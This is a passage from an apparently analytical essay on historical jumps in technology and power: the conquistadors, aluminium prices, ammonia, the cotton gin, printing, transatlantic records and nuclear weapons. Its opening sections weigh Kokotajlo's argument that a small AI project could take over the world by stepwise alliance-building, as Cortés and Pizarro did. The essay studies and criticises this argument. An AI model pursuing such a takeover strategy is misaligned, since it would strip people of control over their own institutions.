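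Subrahmanyam and Parker conclude that even a slight edge was decisive against societies that had been technologically isolated, and that 168 men with 67 horses could never have destroyed the Mughal Empire in India. The difference is mostly due to diffusion, because Asian rulers who lacked a weapon could hire someone who had it.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo was responding to the common view that a single AI system or project could take over the world only if it first became stronger than everyone else combined. He thinks the conquistadors disprove the general principle, and he argues this by ruling out simpler explanations of their conquests.

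Luck or genius might explain one astonishing conqueror, but it is a poor explanation for three from neighbouring countries within about twenty-five years. Technology must be part of the answer, but Kokotajlo doubts that it is all of it. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it expertly and gone home, they would have known the country far better than Cortés did, but Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico.

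He suggests that the missing factor is strategic and diplomatic cunning gained from experience. The Portuguese had spent decades seizing ports and building forts around Africa. Pizarro consulted Cortés in person before leaving for Peru, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. Atahualpa walked into an ambush very like the one that had trapped Moctezuma.

In the talk, he describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which the conqueror persuades people to obey. The conqueror wins a small battle, gains allies and uses them to win a bigger one. At each stage, he only needs to seem a better choice than the rival claimants. He never has to face the whole empire at once, so comparing his original force with the empire's total population is misleading.

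Cortés's victory over the men who came to arrest him supports the emphasis on skill, because they had the same weapons and twice as many men. The thought experiment is weaker evidence for it. Five hundred local warriors would have belonged to an existing state, whose neighbours might have united against it, whereas the Spaniards could present themselves to everybody as useful outsiders. That advantage would come from being outsiders and would require no special cunning.

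Kokotajlo's selection of cases is also open to question. When someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who failed, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve parties that wandered around the Americas and starved, and said that no other major empires were left to attack. But a reader of his predictions post pointed out that the Spaniards had much less success against the Maya, who had no single emperor to kidnap. The last Maya kingdom held out until 1697. So the method worked best against large, recent empires with many resentful subjects.

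### Smallpox

The most common objection is that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, argued that Old World epidemics had wrecked both American empires, and that a society that loses most of its people hardly functions. The political scientist Jason Sharman also thinks disease mattered more than military superiority in the Americas, according to *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, StrategyPage's review of his 2019 book.

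The order of events in Mexico partly supports Kokotajlo. Smallpox arrived with the expedition sent to arrest Cortés and, as Kokotajlo pointed out to one critic, spread after the Spaniards had entered the capital, ruled through its emperor and fled. It also killed the Spaniards' allies. But the occupation had ended in disaster, and Tenochtitlan fell only after the epidemic had passed through it. Cortés could therefore enter the city without smallpox, but it is unclear whether he could have conquered it. Kokotajlo put the chance of winning without smallpox at more than 10 per cent and possibly more than 50.

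Peru is a harder case for Kokotajlo because an epidemic, usually identified as smallpox, probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir in the 1520s, before Pizarro's invasion, and the Incas then fought a civil war over the succession. Kokotajlo replies that civil wars are common anyway, and that even after losing 90 per cent of their strength, the Incas would have been vastly stronger on paper than 168 Spaniards. In his terms, a force that seemed able to conquer a region 10,000 times its size could really conquer one 1,000 times its size, which is still remarkable.

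That reply assumes that power falls in proportion to population. Barnett argued that it falls much faster, because the dead include the commanders and officials who hold an army together. Neither had evidence from comparable epidemics to settle the question. In Peru, at least, the deaths of leaders seem to have mattered more than the total number of deaths.

Kokotajlo also replies that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. This is true, so smallpox cannot explain all three campaigns. He at first added a caveat to his post limiting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew it after reading three long history books. But Albuquerque's campaign took place amid chaos and disruption even without the disease.

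### Allies and local wars

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall stresses that African and native fighters vastly outnumbered the conquistadors. Many native people saw the conquest as their own civil war, in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary role. ICT News reports that Restall also names Spanish steel, along with disease and political rivalries, as a cause of the Aztec defeat.

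Kokotajlo accepts the point about numbers and says that native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army, though his own estimates for the siege of Tenochtitlan imply about 99 per cent. If both armies had something like a hundred thousand men or more, the Spaniards tipped a fairly even contest, and the ratio of 500 men to an empire of millions is weak evidence of how strong their weapons were.

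Kokotajlo would answer that recruiting those allies was the achievement. That is partly fair, and it fits his picture of a force that grows with each victory. But the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to fight, and they were using Cortés as much as he was using them. After the war Spain broke its treaties with its allies, but for a long time it could not rule closely, and officials kept local rulers in place and collected tribute through the existing system. Epidemics kept killing native people for generations while settlers kept arriving. These later changes probably do more to explain why Spanish power lasted than how Cortés won.

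Kokotajlo also wrote that civil war was not involved in Albuquerque's success. That is strictly true, but Stephens describes many local divisions. Timoja, a Hindu sea captain, supplied troops, told Albuquerque that the sultan's main army had left, and urged him to attack Goa a second time. People around the city had already revolted. The sultan died ten days after the assault, leaving a boy on the throne and restless provincial governors. One Muslim historian records that the chief minister then let the Portuguese keep the island on condition that they left the surrounding districts alone.

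At Malacca, Albuquerque protected the Hindu merchants, and the head of the Javanese community lent him 600 men to pursue the fleeing sultan. (Albuquerque later had the Javanese leader beheaded for plotting.) China refused the sultan's appeal for help, and the king of Siam welcomed the news of his defeat.

### Ports and continents

Albuquerque never tried to conquer India. Ports suited the Portuguese because ships could supply them with guns, food and men, and because a few hundred soldiers could defend a fort on the shore. He left 400 soldiers at Goa and 400 at Malacca. Subrahmanyam and Parker consider the European artillery fortress the one asset that worked everywhere, since local armies in South Asia usually failed to take one. The Portuguese could hold such ports for a century or more, but they could not march far inland. They lost when they fought the Mughals directly at Hughli, in Bengal,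 in 1632.

The ports also failed to deliver the trade monopoly that Kokotajlo describes as the plan. Muslim merchants from Kerala kept sailing to Gujarat and the Red Sea in defiance of the Portuguese. Kokotajlo replied to this kind of objection that it made no difference to his argument whether Albuquerque took ports or empires, because he still beat much larger opponents, and Malacca was a state in its own right. That answers the claim that Albuquerque achieved nothing, but it doesn't make Goa a precedent for ruling a continent, since a sultan might reasonably give up an island that he would have fought for if the invaders had threatened his capital.

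### How much technology explains

Technology explains the largest share of the outcome in Peru. Pizarro had hardly any allies at Cajamarca, and his 168 men, had they been on foot with obsidian swords, would have had little hope of escaping alive, let alone of capturing the emperor. The civil war explains why Atahualpa was there and why some of his subjects were glad to see him captured.

The Spaniards' technological lead was probably necessary for the conquest of Mexico but clearly not sufficient. Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for decades without threatening their capital, yet it helped destroy the city two years after the Spaniards arrived. Horses, steel and brigantines account for a good part of that change, but so do Cortés's leadership and the smallpox epidemic, and nobody can say precisely how much each contributed.

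Albuquerque's ships let him reach the ports, choose when to attack and escape when he lost, but they explain much less of what happened ashore. In 1510 he attacked Goa twice, with similar weapons and a similar number of men. He could not hold the city in the spring, when Yusuf Adil Shah brought his main army against it, but he kept it after November, when that army was far away.

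## Cheap aluminium and other falls in cost

A pound of aluminium cost about $12 in Paris in the 1860s. In 1895 American buyers paid 59 cents. People who think technology can move in leaps often cite this fall in price. It differs from the cases of chariots and conquistadors because it was a change in the cost of making something.

The aluminium market crashed in several steps, and the new electrical process for making the metal did not cause the first. In the popular version, given in Slate's *Blogging the Periodic Table*, the world makes perhaps a few ounces a month for decades, then inventors learn to use electricity and the market crashes. The figure of a few ounces is certainly wrong. The French works alone reached 5,000 pounds a year, according to *The American Creator of the Aluminum Age* (Oskison, 1914), a magazine article about the American co-inventor of the electrical process.

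### Why a common metal was expensive

Aluminium is the most common metal in the Earth's crust, or the second most common if silicon counts as a metal, as it does in the U.S. Geological Survey's *Aluminum Statistics and Information*. It binds oxygen so tightly that miners do not find it as metal. Smelters can make iron by heating ore with coke, whose carbon removes the oxygen. The same method works on alumina, the oxide of aluminium, only at around 2,000 °C, and much of the metal then combines with the carbon.

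In 1827 the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler avoided the oxide. He started from aluminium chloride and used potassium to strip away the chlorine, which gave him a grey powder. In 1854 the French chemist Henri Sainte-Claire Deville turned to sodium, which was cheaper and safer:

AlCl₃ + 3 Na → Al + 3 NaCl

Making a pound of aluminium this way takes at least 2.6 pounds of sodium, and Oskison puts the practical figure at three. Sodium was also hard to make. In 1883 the chemist Walter Weldon broke down the costs at the French works. Alumina accounted for 10 per cent, turning it into chloride for 33 per cent, and the sodium and the final reaction for 57 per cent.

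Those shares limit what any one improvement could achieve. If an invention removes a fraction *s* of the cost and leaves the rest alone, the price can fall only to (1 − *s*) of its old level. Removing the sodium stage would have brought $12 metal down to about $5. Removing the chloride stage as well would have brought it to about $1.20, and from there only cheaper alumina could help. (This treats price as roughly equal to cost, though the French makers presumably took some profit.)

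In 1886 the American chemist Hamilton Castner patented a process that cut the price of sodium from about a dollar a pound to 25 cents or less. His English works opened in 1888, and by 1889 it was making 500 pounds of aluminium a day and selling it at $4 a pound. The three pounds of sodium needed for each pound of aluminium still cost about 75 cents, so this route could not have produced aluminium at 59 cents a pound.

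### The Hall–Héroult process

Charles Martin Hall, who had just graduated from Oberlin College in Ohio, wanted to use an electric current to remove the oxygen from alumina. The alumina has to be liquid for this to work, and it melts at over 2,000 °C. Dissolving an aluminium salt in water doesn't work either, because the current splits the water first, so Hall needed another solvent.

In February 1886, at the age of 22, Charles Martin Hall found that cryolite, a mineral made of sodium, aluminium and fluorine, was a good solvent for alumina. When molten, it dissolved more than a quarter of its own weight. His first attempt to electrolyse the solution failed, and he blamed the clay crucible. When he lined the crucible with carbon, he got small globules of aluminium. Two months later, Paul Héroult announced the same process in France.

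A modern cell works in much the same way. A steel box with a carbon lining holds the cryolite, at close to 980 °C according to AlCircle's *AI in aluminium smelters*. Workers add alumina, which dissolves. Current enters through carbon blocks that hang in the bath (the anodes) and leaves through the floor. At the floor, the aluminium gains electrons and becomes liquid metal, which is slightly heavier than the bath and collects in a pool. At the anodes, oxygen joins with the carbon and leaves as carbon dioxide:

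2 Al₂O₃ + 3 C → 4 Al + 3 CO₂

The carbon anodes slowly burn away, using at least a third of a pound of carbon for each pound of metal. The burning carbon supplies some of the energy that the current would otherwise have to supply. Hall had also tried platinum anodes, which were too expensive, and had spent a year on copper ones before giving them up. The cryolite mostly stays in the bath, so workers keep adding alumina and drawing off metal. The process needs neither sodium nor chloride, which together made up nine-tenths of the cost in Weldon's breakdown.

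Hall's process took more than two years to work commercially. His first backers left in October 1886. The Cowles company, which made aluminium alloys at Lockport in New York, gave him a year's trial, but a black deposit kept clogging the bath. Hall thought a larger bath would prevent the deposit. Cowles did not believe him, and in 1888 Hall found new backers in Pittsburgh. The larger bath did prevent the deposit, and it also let him do without a furnace, since the current alone kept the cryolite molten. A small pot loses heat through its walls too quickly for that, so part of the gain appeared only at a certain scale.

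### What else had to be ready

Deville made aluminium by electricity in 1854, from molten chloride, but his batteries used up so much zinc that he went back to sodium. The dynamo removed that obstacle. By the late 1880s engineers were building large dynamos for electric lighting, and Hall's company could buy them. These machines were an overhang, although most factories took decades to make good use of them.

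Hall's first Pittsburgh plant had 50 horsepower and made 50 pounds a day. By early 1911 the company was using 140,000 horsepower to make 40 million pounds a year, or about three-quarters of a pound a day per horsepower. If Oskison's figures are right, a pound of aluminium took no less power after two decades of improvement. The company had gone where power was cheap, and was the first customer for electricity from Niagara Falls.

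Cheap aluminium also required cheap, pure alumina. Iron and silicon give up their oxygen more easily than aluminium does, so any that gets into the bath ends up in the metal. In the late 1880s an Austrian chemist, Carl Josef Bayer, patented a cheap way of removing these impurities from bauxite, the usual ore. The refiner dissolves crushed bauxite in hot caustic soda under pressure, and the iron stays behind as red mud. As the liquid cools, aluminium hydroxide crystallises out, and roasting turns it into alumina.

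By Weldon's figures, when aluminium sold for $12 a pound, the alumina in each pound cost up to $1.20. However cheap electrolysis became, aluminium could not sell profitably at 59 cents a pound until alumina became cheaper too.

### The price series

The usual source for the price of aluminium is Plunkert's table in *Aluminum*, a chapter of a US Geological Survey report. She gives $17 a pound for 1850, $9 for 1872 and $8 for 1887, but no further figure until 1895, when the price was 58.7 cents. AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020) describes this as a fall from $8 to $0.58 within eight years, after a fall of only $1 in the previous fifteen. It also warns that the sources conflict seriously and that some of Plunkert's figures may be wrong by orders of magnitude.

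At least one of her dates must be wrong, since there was no aluminium trade in 1850. The $17 matches the Paris price of 1859. Oskison's series falls from $90 in 1855 to $12 by 1862 and is still at $12 in 1886. Scientific American's *Aluminium* (1858) gives 300 francs a kilogram, or about $27 a pound, which fits a steep early fall. American customs records also suggest that Plunkert's $8 is low. Importers declared 797 pounds of aluminium in the year to June 1887, at an average of $11.87 a pound.

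| Year | Dollars a pound | How producers made it |
|---|---|---|
| 1855 | 90 | Sodium |
| 1859 | 17 | Sodium |
| 1862 | 12 | Sodium |
| 1886 | 12 | Sodium |
| 1887 | 8 | Unclear |
| 1888 | 4.84 | Almost certainly sodium, in England |
| 1889 | 2 | Hall's process |
| 1891 | 1.50 | Hall's process |
| 1895 | 0.59 | Hall's process |

Hall's company cut its aluminium price to $2 in November 1889. Oskison dates the $2 price to November 1888, but the company was still asking $4.50 during 1889.

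The price had therefore fallen sharply once before, by a factor of 7.5 in the seven years to 1862, or about 25 per cent a year. The later fall, from $8 to 59 cents in eight years, was about 28 per cent a year. The drop to about $5 in 1888 came from using cheaper sodium in the old chemical process. This drop is close to what Weldon's cost shares imply for removing the sodium stage altogether, but that is partly luck, because Castner's sodium still cost something and his partners had also made the chloride cheaper.

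### How many years ahead?

AI Impacts lists aluminium among the cases it has only partly investigated. It does not estimate how many years of progress the jump represented, though its usual method can produce an estimate.

On Plunkert's figures, the price fell by 6.7 cents a year from 1872 to 1887. At that rate, the drop from $8 to 58.7 cents would have taken 111 years. It took eight, so the discontinuity is 103 years. A price falling from $8 in a straight line at that rate reaches zero after 120 years, so no invention could have produced a larger discontinuity than that on this measure. Percentages make more sense for a price. The price fell by about 0.8 per cent a year from 1872 to 1887, and using that rate the discontinuity is 325 years.

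These numbers depend on a one-dollar change between two doubtful prices. If the trend starts at $90 in 1855 instead, the price had been falling by about 7 per cent a year, and the whole drop is only 27 years ahead of that trend. If the trend runs from $12 in 1862 to $12 in 1886, the earlier rate of progress is zero and the formula gives infinity.

Treating 1887 to 1895 as one jump also leaves out the prices in between. The first three rows below show one record at a time, with the trend updated after each.

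| Step | Trend from $9 in 1872 | Trend from $90 in 1855 |
|---|---|---|
| $8 to $4.84, 1887 to 1888 | 63 years | 6 years |
| $4.84 to $2, 1888 to 1889 | 22 years | 9 years |
| $2 to 59 cents, 1889 to 1895 | 8 years | 5 years |
| The whole fall as one jump | 325 years | 27 years |

Measured against the short trend, cheaper sodium produced the largest discontinuity and Hall's process the second largest. Against the long trend, no single step reaches the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. Aluminium is therefore a much weaker example of a discontinuity than its reputation suggests, but it is still a good example of lumpy progress. Its price stayed roughly flat for over twenty years up to 1885, and by 1895 it had fallen to a twentieth of that level.

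### Patents, monopoly and the wait for aircraft

Hall applied for his patent in July 1886 and received it in April 1889, according to Judge William Howard Taft's ruling in a suit that Hall's Pittsburgh Reduction Company brought against Cowles. Cowles had turned Hall away in 1888. It later hired one of his furnace operators, and in January 1891 it began making pure aluminium itself.

According to *Patent wars and vertical integration* (Hanners, 2017), Pittsburgh was charging $1.50 when Cowles offered metal for as little as $1. A judge barred Cowles from expanding its output or selling below a price set by Pittsburgh, which chose $1.50. The order held up the American price for several months. European makers began offering aluminium at 56 cents, and Pittsburgh cut its price to 50 cents, close to its cost. Costs had probably been well below the price for a while, so some of the suddenness of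 the fall was due to law and competition.

Taft ruled for Pittsburgh in January 1893. Cowles then sued over a patent it had bought from the inventor Charles Bradley, which covered using the current to melt the ore as well as to split it. Bradley had never put the idea into practice, and one argument in court was that he had spent only two or three days on it. But an appeals judge decided for Cowles in 1903, and the two companies settled within days. Pittsburgh paid for a licence, and Cowles agreed to stay out of making pure aluminium.

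Bradley's patent ran until February 1909, almost three years longer than Hall's, so the settlement extended the monopoly. In Plunkert's table, the price stayed around 33 cents from 1899 to 1904, rose to 45 cents in 1907 and fell to 22 cents in 1909. The timing of the fall fits the end of the patent, though a financial panic in 1907 probably also contributed.

By then the company, which took the name Alcoa in 1907, owned about 90 per cent of the bauxite worth mining in the United States. It remained the country's only significant maker of new aluminium until the Second World War. In 1945 Judge Learned Hand ruled on the government's claim that it had monopolised the market. According to EBSCO's *Alcoa Is Convicted of Violating the Sherman Antitrust Act*, the company was convicted for its market share alone, without any predatory acts.

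None of this gave the United States a lead over other countries. Héroult had the same process at the same time, most of Europe adopted it within about three years, and by 1911 European works were making 100 million pounds a year. The long monopoly covered only the United States, and it rested more on patents, ore and scale than on knowledge that rivals lacked.

Hall's plant was making perhaps 18,000 pounds a year at the end of 1888, and American output reached a million pounds by 1895, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Metal Prices in the United States Through 2010* (2013). Deville's metal had gone mostly into brooches, thimbles and other small luxuries. Cheap aluminium went into steelmaking, where a little of it removes unwanted oxygen, and then into saucepans, power cables and car crankcases. Buyers did not switch automatically, and producers kept the price low in the early 1900s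 to compete with copper for electrical work. American consumption rose from under 9 million pounds in 1904 to over 72 million in 1914, according to *Our mineral reserves*.

Aluminium's use in aircraft came later still, and the metal became strategically important some fifty years after its price collapsed. Pure aluminium is too soft for most structural parts, and a strong alloy arrived only after 1906, when the German metallurgist Alfred Wilm found that adding a little copper and magnesium made it harden with age. War demand more than tripled the price between 1914 and 1916. In 1939 American aircraft makers used twice as much aluminium as in 1937, and between 1940 and 1943 the aluminium industry's use of electricity rose about fivefold.

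### Ammonia, cotton and books

Judging from aluminium, a price seems to collapse only when one step removes the largest cost at a time when the other inputs are cheap and buyers want the product at the new price. People also cite the Haber process, the cotton gin and the printing press as sudden jumps in production, but each meets these conditions only in part.

The Haber process makes ammonia, the basis of most fertiliser, by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen under high pressure with a catalyst. It reached industrial scale in 1913, and much of the nitrogen in human bodies today has passed through the process. AI Impacts found that it cut the energy needed to fix nitrogen by around 60 per cent compared with a method eight years older. That method had cut energy use by at least half compared with another developed two years before it.

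Haber's step, a 60 per cent cut over eight years, works out at about 11 per cent a year, which is slower than the 29 per cent a year of a halving in two years. Haber's step may have been the one that made the process affordable, which would be a threshold effect. AI Impacts has suspended its original verdict of no discontinuity while it looks into a problem with the data.

Synthetic ammonia also spread gradually. The United States was still importing a lot of nitrogen from Chile in the 1920s, and output of a rival fertiliser, calcium cyanamide, did not peak until 1945. Energy was an important cost, but ammonia plants also needed expensive high-pressure equipment, and competing sources of nitrogen did not cost much more. Germany gained most at first, because the British blockade cut off its Chilean nitrate during the First World War and its factories needed ammonia for explosives.

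Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 separated cotton fibre from the seeds by pulling it through a grate with wire teeth, whereas older gins pinched it off between rollers. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin* gives the standard account, in which American cotton output rose from two million pounds to more than sixty million within about a decade.

AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* measures pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, and puts Whitney's gin 10 to 25 years ahead of trend. It puts two earlier machines, a foot-powered gin recorded in 1747 and Joseph Eve's self-feeding gin of 1788, more than a thousand years ahead. Those two figures are hardly believable, because the trend before them was almost flat, at about 0.05 per cent a year, and rested on very few records. Any improvement on such a trend looks enormous,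 as with aluminium's plateau. But the figures do suggest that progress had sped up well before Whitney.

Cotton output was already growing very fast before Eli Whitney invented his gin in 1793, and it stayed on much the same path afterwards. Most plantations had one of the new gins within five years, yet some growers kept their foot gins for another sixty. Whitney's machine damaged the fibre, which textile makers disliked, but it could clean the short-staple cotton that grew inland. It therefore removed a large cost for some growers and was of little use to others. Whitney also had no monopoly like the one in aluminium, because other mechanics copied and improved his design almost at once.

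The Eli Whitney Museum's *The Cotton Gin and Its Legacies* links the cotton boom to a massive increase in slavery and to the expulsion of Native American tribes from their land. If cotton was already expanding at that rate, the gin alone probably explains less of these changes than the usual account implies. Still, planters could hardly have kept expanding inland without some cheap way to clean short-staple cotton. The evidence is limited, and *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, a 2026 conference poster, states that very few historians have studied the machine itself.

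Printing comes closest to aluminium in the size of the cost it removed. According to Our World in Data, a press in Florence in 1483 charged three florins to produce 1,025 copies of a work by Plato, while a scribe would have charged one florin for a single copy, so printing made copying about 340 times cheaper. Yet book prices in the Netherlands fell only about fivefold between 1460 and 1550, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*. If nothing else had changed, copying would have made up about four-fifths of the original price, and paper, binding and selling most of the rest.

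English book prices also dropped sharply after the printing press. But there are only 32 price quotations from before 1450, and they offer weak evidence of a similar drop around 1350, when paper may have been replacing parchment. The press looks like a discontinuity if the trend starts after that earlier drop, but may not if the trend includes it.

Book production in Western Europe doubled about every 104 years before the press and about every 43 years afterwards. Annual growth therefore rose from 0.7 to 1.6 per cent, a large change over a century but one that would be hard to notice in a decade. The historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden, who compiled the figures, argue that cheaper books made it more worthwhile to learn to read, and that the new readers then bought more books. Few of those buyers existed in 1450, which probably helps explain why a 341-fold saving took so long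 to show up in the number of books.

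## Thresholds and new physical effects, from the telegraph to the atomic bomb

In June 1919 the record speed for crossing the Atlantic rose about fourfold in a single trip. That jump and the atomic bomb were both much more abrupt than the fall in the price of aluminium, but they had different causes. Aircraft had been getting faster for sixteen years before any could fly far enough to compete with ships on the Atlantic route. The atomic bomb used a source of energy that no earlier explosive had used.

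### The first non-stop flight

Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years, and by 1909 the record average speed was about 26 knots. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown, two British airmen, flew a modified Vickers Vimy bomber from Newfoundland to the west of Ireland in about 16 hours, at an average of 106 knots. AI Impacts puts the flight 351 years ahead of trend.

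That estimate assumes the earlier record rose in a straight line. Assuming constant percentage growth instead gives a steeper trend. The liner *Oregon* held the record at 18.6 knots in 1884, so the record grew by about 1.35 per cent a year up to 1909. At that rate it would have reached 106 knots about 94 years after Alcock and Brown did, so their flight was a very large jump under either assumption.

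Aircraft themselves made no such jump in 1919. AI Impacts also examined airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 and found only one discontinuity of more than ten years, from a British jet in 1956. Engineers were gradually improving both speed and range. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and the shortest Atlantic crossing was about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes could not set an Atlantic speed record until their range reached that distance, so sixteen years of gains in speed entered the record at once.

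Much of the jump in Atlantic crossing speed came from the wait for an aeroplane with enough range. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which liners reached in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been six years ahead of the ships, too few for AI Impacts to count as a substantial discontinuity. Later aircraft would then have raised the Atlantic record in modest steps. The rise from 30 miles an hour in 1903 to 122 in 1919 averages about 9 per cent a year, so each extra year of waiting made the eventual jump about 7 per cent larger.

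The war partly determined when the flight took place. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the first crossing but suspended it until the fighting ended, when several crews set out to win it. The winners flew a bomber developed for the war.

Crossing the ocean by air remained difficult after the flight. Alcock and Brown's aircraft had two seats and carried a great deal of fuel, and it landed nose-down in a bog. Airlines did not begin regular scheduled passenger service across the Atlantic by aeroplane until 1939. An aircraft needed 1,600 miles of range to break the record, but to compete with liners for customers it also needed a useful load, some margin for bad weather and a reasonable chance of arriving.

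### Missiles that had to be fast

The next large jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic came in August 1957, when the Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, the R-7. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the missile travelled at about 10,000 knots, a discontinuity equal to about 500 years of progress at previous rates. According to AI Impacts, the minimum time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York fell from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes.

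A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees travels a distance

R = v² ÷ g

where v is its launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its speed over the ground is v ÷ √2, or √(gR ÷ 2). For a range of 1,600 miles, that comes to about 3,550 metres a second, or 6,900 knots. A slower missile would fall into the sea. An aeroplane can cross an ocean slowly if it carries enough fuel, but a ballistic missile has to cross at thousands of knots or not at all.

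AI Impacts is unsure how fast the R-7 flew, but calculates that it was at least a hundred years ahead of trend unless it travelled at less than 2,314 knots. At that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres, so its exact speed matters little.

Someone watching two trends could have forecast this jump. Rockets were getting faster more quickly than aircraft were, and the range needed to cross the ocean implied a speed far above the aircraft record. Germany's V-2 rocket of 1944 had a range of about 200 miles, for which the formula gives a ground speed of about 2,400 knots. That was already several times the speed of any aeroplane, though it did not count on the Atlantic route. Range grows with the square of speed, so reaching eight times as far as the V-2 required a rocket slightly less than three times as fast. (If rockets had improved no faster than aircraft, they would have crossed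 the ocean much later and might not have broken the record by much.)

Some people at the time came close to making this forecast, though it is easier in hindsight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM*, American air force leaders of the 1940s saw the missile's potential but expected to rely on bombers for the next ten years. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet Union/Russia*, the Soviet government began a large missile programme based on German technology in May 1946. The R-7 flew eleven years later. So people could have predicted the missile's speed from physics and its approximate date from the pace of the work.

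The R-7 was a poor weapon. New Space Economy, a website on the space industry, reports that crews needed up to 20 hours to prepare one for launch and that American spy planes could easily see its enormous launch sites. The Soviet military soon replaced it with better missiles. The R-7 was much more useful to the Soviet space programme, which used it to launch Sputnik two months after the first successful test.

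### Telegraph cables under the ocean

By the 1850s the telegraph was routine on land, but messages from New York to London still went by ship, which took more than a week at best. In August 1858 a company led by the American businessman Cyrus Field completed a cable across the ocean. Queen Victoria's 98-word message took 16 hours to send, and President James Buchanan's 149 words took 10, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). The signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them. One engineer tried raising the voltage, which destroyed the cable's insulation after about 400 messages.

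The cable lasted only a few weeks, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts it 2,085 years ahead of trend, measured by the speed of a 140-character message. Its advantage over ships shrank as messages got longer. The queen's message went at about six words an hour. At that rate, 1,400 words would have taken nine and a half days, about as long as a ship, and anything longer would have arrived sooner by post. At Buchanan's faster rate, the break-even length is about 3,400 words. The cable could bring a merchant the price of cotton more than a week sooner, but it might not have saved a newspaper any time on the full text of a long speech.

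A cable that stops short of the far shore carries no messages, so this was also a threshold. In 1865 Field's ship lost the end of a new cable after laying more than a thousand miles of it. In July 1866 the *Great Eastern* laid a cable all the way across, and messages were passing less than a day after the ship reached port. This cable was so much better than the 1858 one that the earlier record is almost invisible on a graph showing both. Yet AI Impacts puts the 1866 cable only 1,335 years ahead of trend, probably because the trend by then included the 1858 cable.

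These figures also depend on measuring only transatlantic communication. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) used a broader metric, the information a link can carry per second multiplied by the distance it covers. It found no discontinuity of more than ten years across all technologies from 1840 to 2015. Engineers were steadily improving telegraph links, but the Atlantic record changed only when a link was long enough to affect it.

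Individuals may have affected the timing. Field led all five attempts and put in much of the money himself. Most of the eight-year wait for a second working cable came from a lack of support after the first failure, so without him the wait might have been years longer. Someone else's cable would still have produced much the same jump, because the size of the jump came from the difference in speed between electricity and steamships.

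Unlike a new weapon, the transatlantic cable was available to both countries at once and to anyone who could pay. The London *Times* worried about the strain on merchants, who had lost their afternoons when a second daily mail arrived and their evenings when the telegraph came. *The Transatlantic Telegraph Will Concentrate Money and Power* reprints *The Nation*'s 1866 forecast of a future of large industrial combines and managers. If the cable gave anyone a lasting advantage, it probably helped big firms more than small ones.

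### Energy from the nucleus

The speed records of 1919 and 1957 could be predicted from trends because engineers were already building aircraft and rockets, but nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb by extending the trend in explosives.

An explosive's relative effectiveness is the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of its weight. From gunpowder to the strongest chemical explosives of the early 1940s, this measure rose from about 0.5 to about 2, or two doublings in roughly a thousand years. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki had a relative effectiveness of about 4,500, eleven more doublings. Treating the earlier rise as exponential puts the bomb seven thousand years ahead of trend. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, it was still more than three thousand years ahead if the trend is linear or leaves out gunpowder.

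Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging atoms, while an atomic bomb releases it by fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium releases about 80 million megajoules, compared with 4.6 for a kilogram of TNT. The plutonium bomb released far less energy per kilogram than this because nearly all of its weight, more than four tonnes, was casing, ordinary explosive and plutonium that did not split. Only about one kilogram underwent fission, producing an explosion equal to about 21,000 tons of TNT.

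Katja Grace, founder of AI Impacts, asked in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015) why the first atomic bomb was already so powerful. Part of her answer is that physics leaves a gap between chemical and nuclear energy sources. The most energetic chemical fuels hold about a thousandth as much energy per kilogram as the weakest nuclear source she lists.

That cannot be the whole answer, because the first version of a fundamentally better technology is often barely better than what it replaces. The first jet-powered cars that beat piston-engined ones were not much faster, but the land speed record's average annual gain then rose from 1.8 miles an hour to 164. Lasers could in principle produce light far more intense than any lamp, but AI Impacts found no jump in light intensity when they arrived, because the first ones were weak.

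A weak atomic bomb was much harder to make, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass, which is enough material close together for each fission to cause, on average, more than one other. In a small lump, most neutrons escape through the surface before they hit another nucleus, and the reaction dies out. The City of Nagasaki's *About the Atomic Bomb* explains that the designers of the Hiroshima bomb kept its uranium in two pieces, each below the critical mass, and used an explosive to bring them together. Half as much uranium would have produced no nuclear explosion.

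A reader of Grace's post objected that weak nuclear weapons exist. The American Davy Crockett had a yield equal to only about 10 tons of TNT, and a bomb made from poor-quality plutonium may fizzle. This is a good objection to the claim that small nuclear explosions are impossible. But the Davy Crockett's warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so it was more than four hundred times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. It also came more than a decade after the first bombs, whose designers had little material, were trying to win a war and had no reason to seek a low yield.

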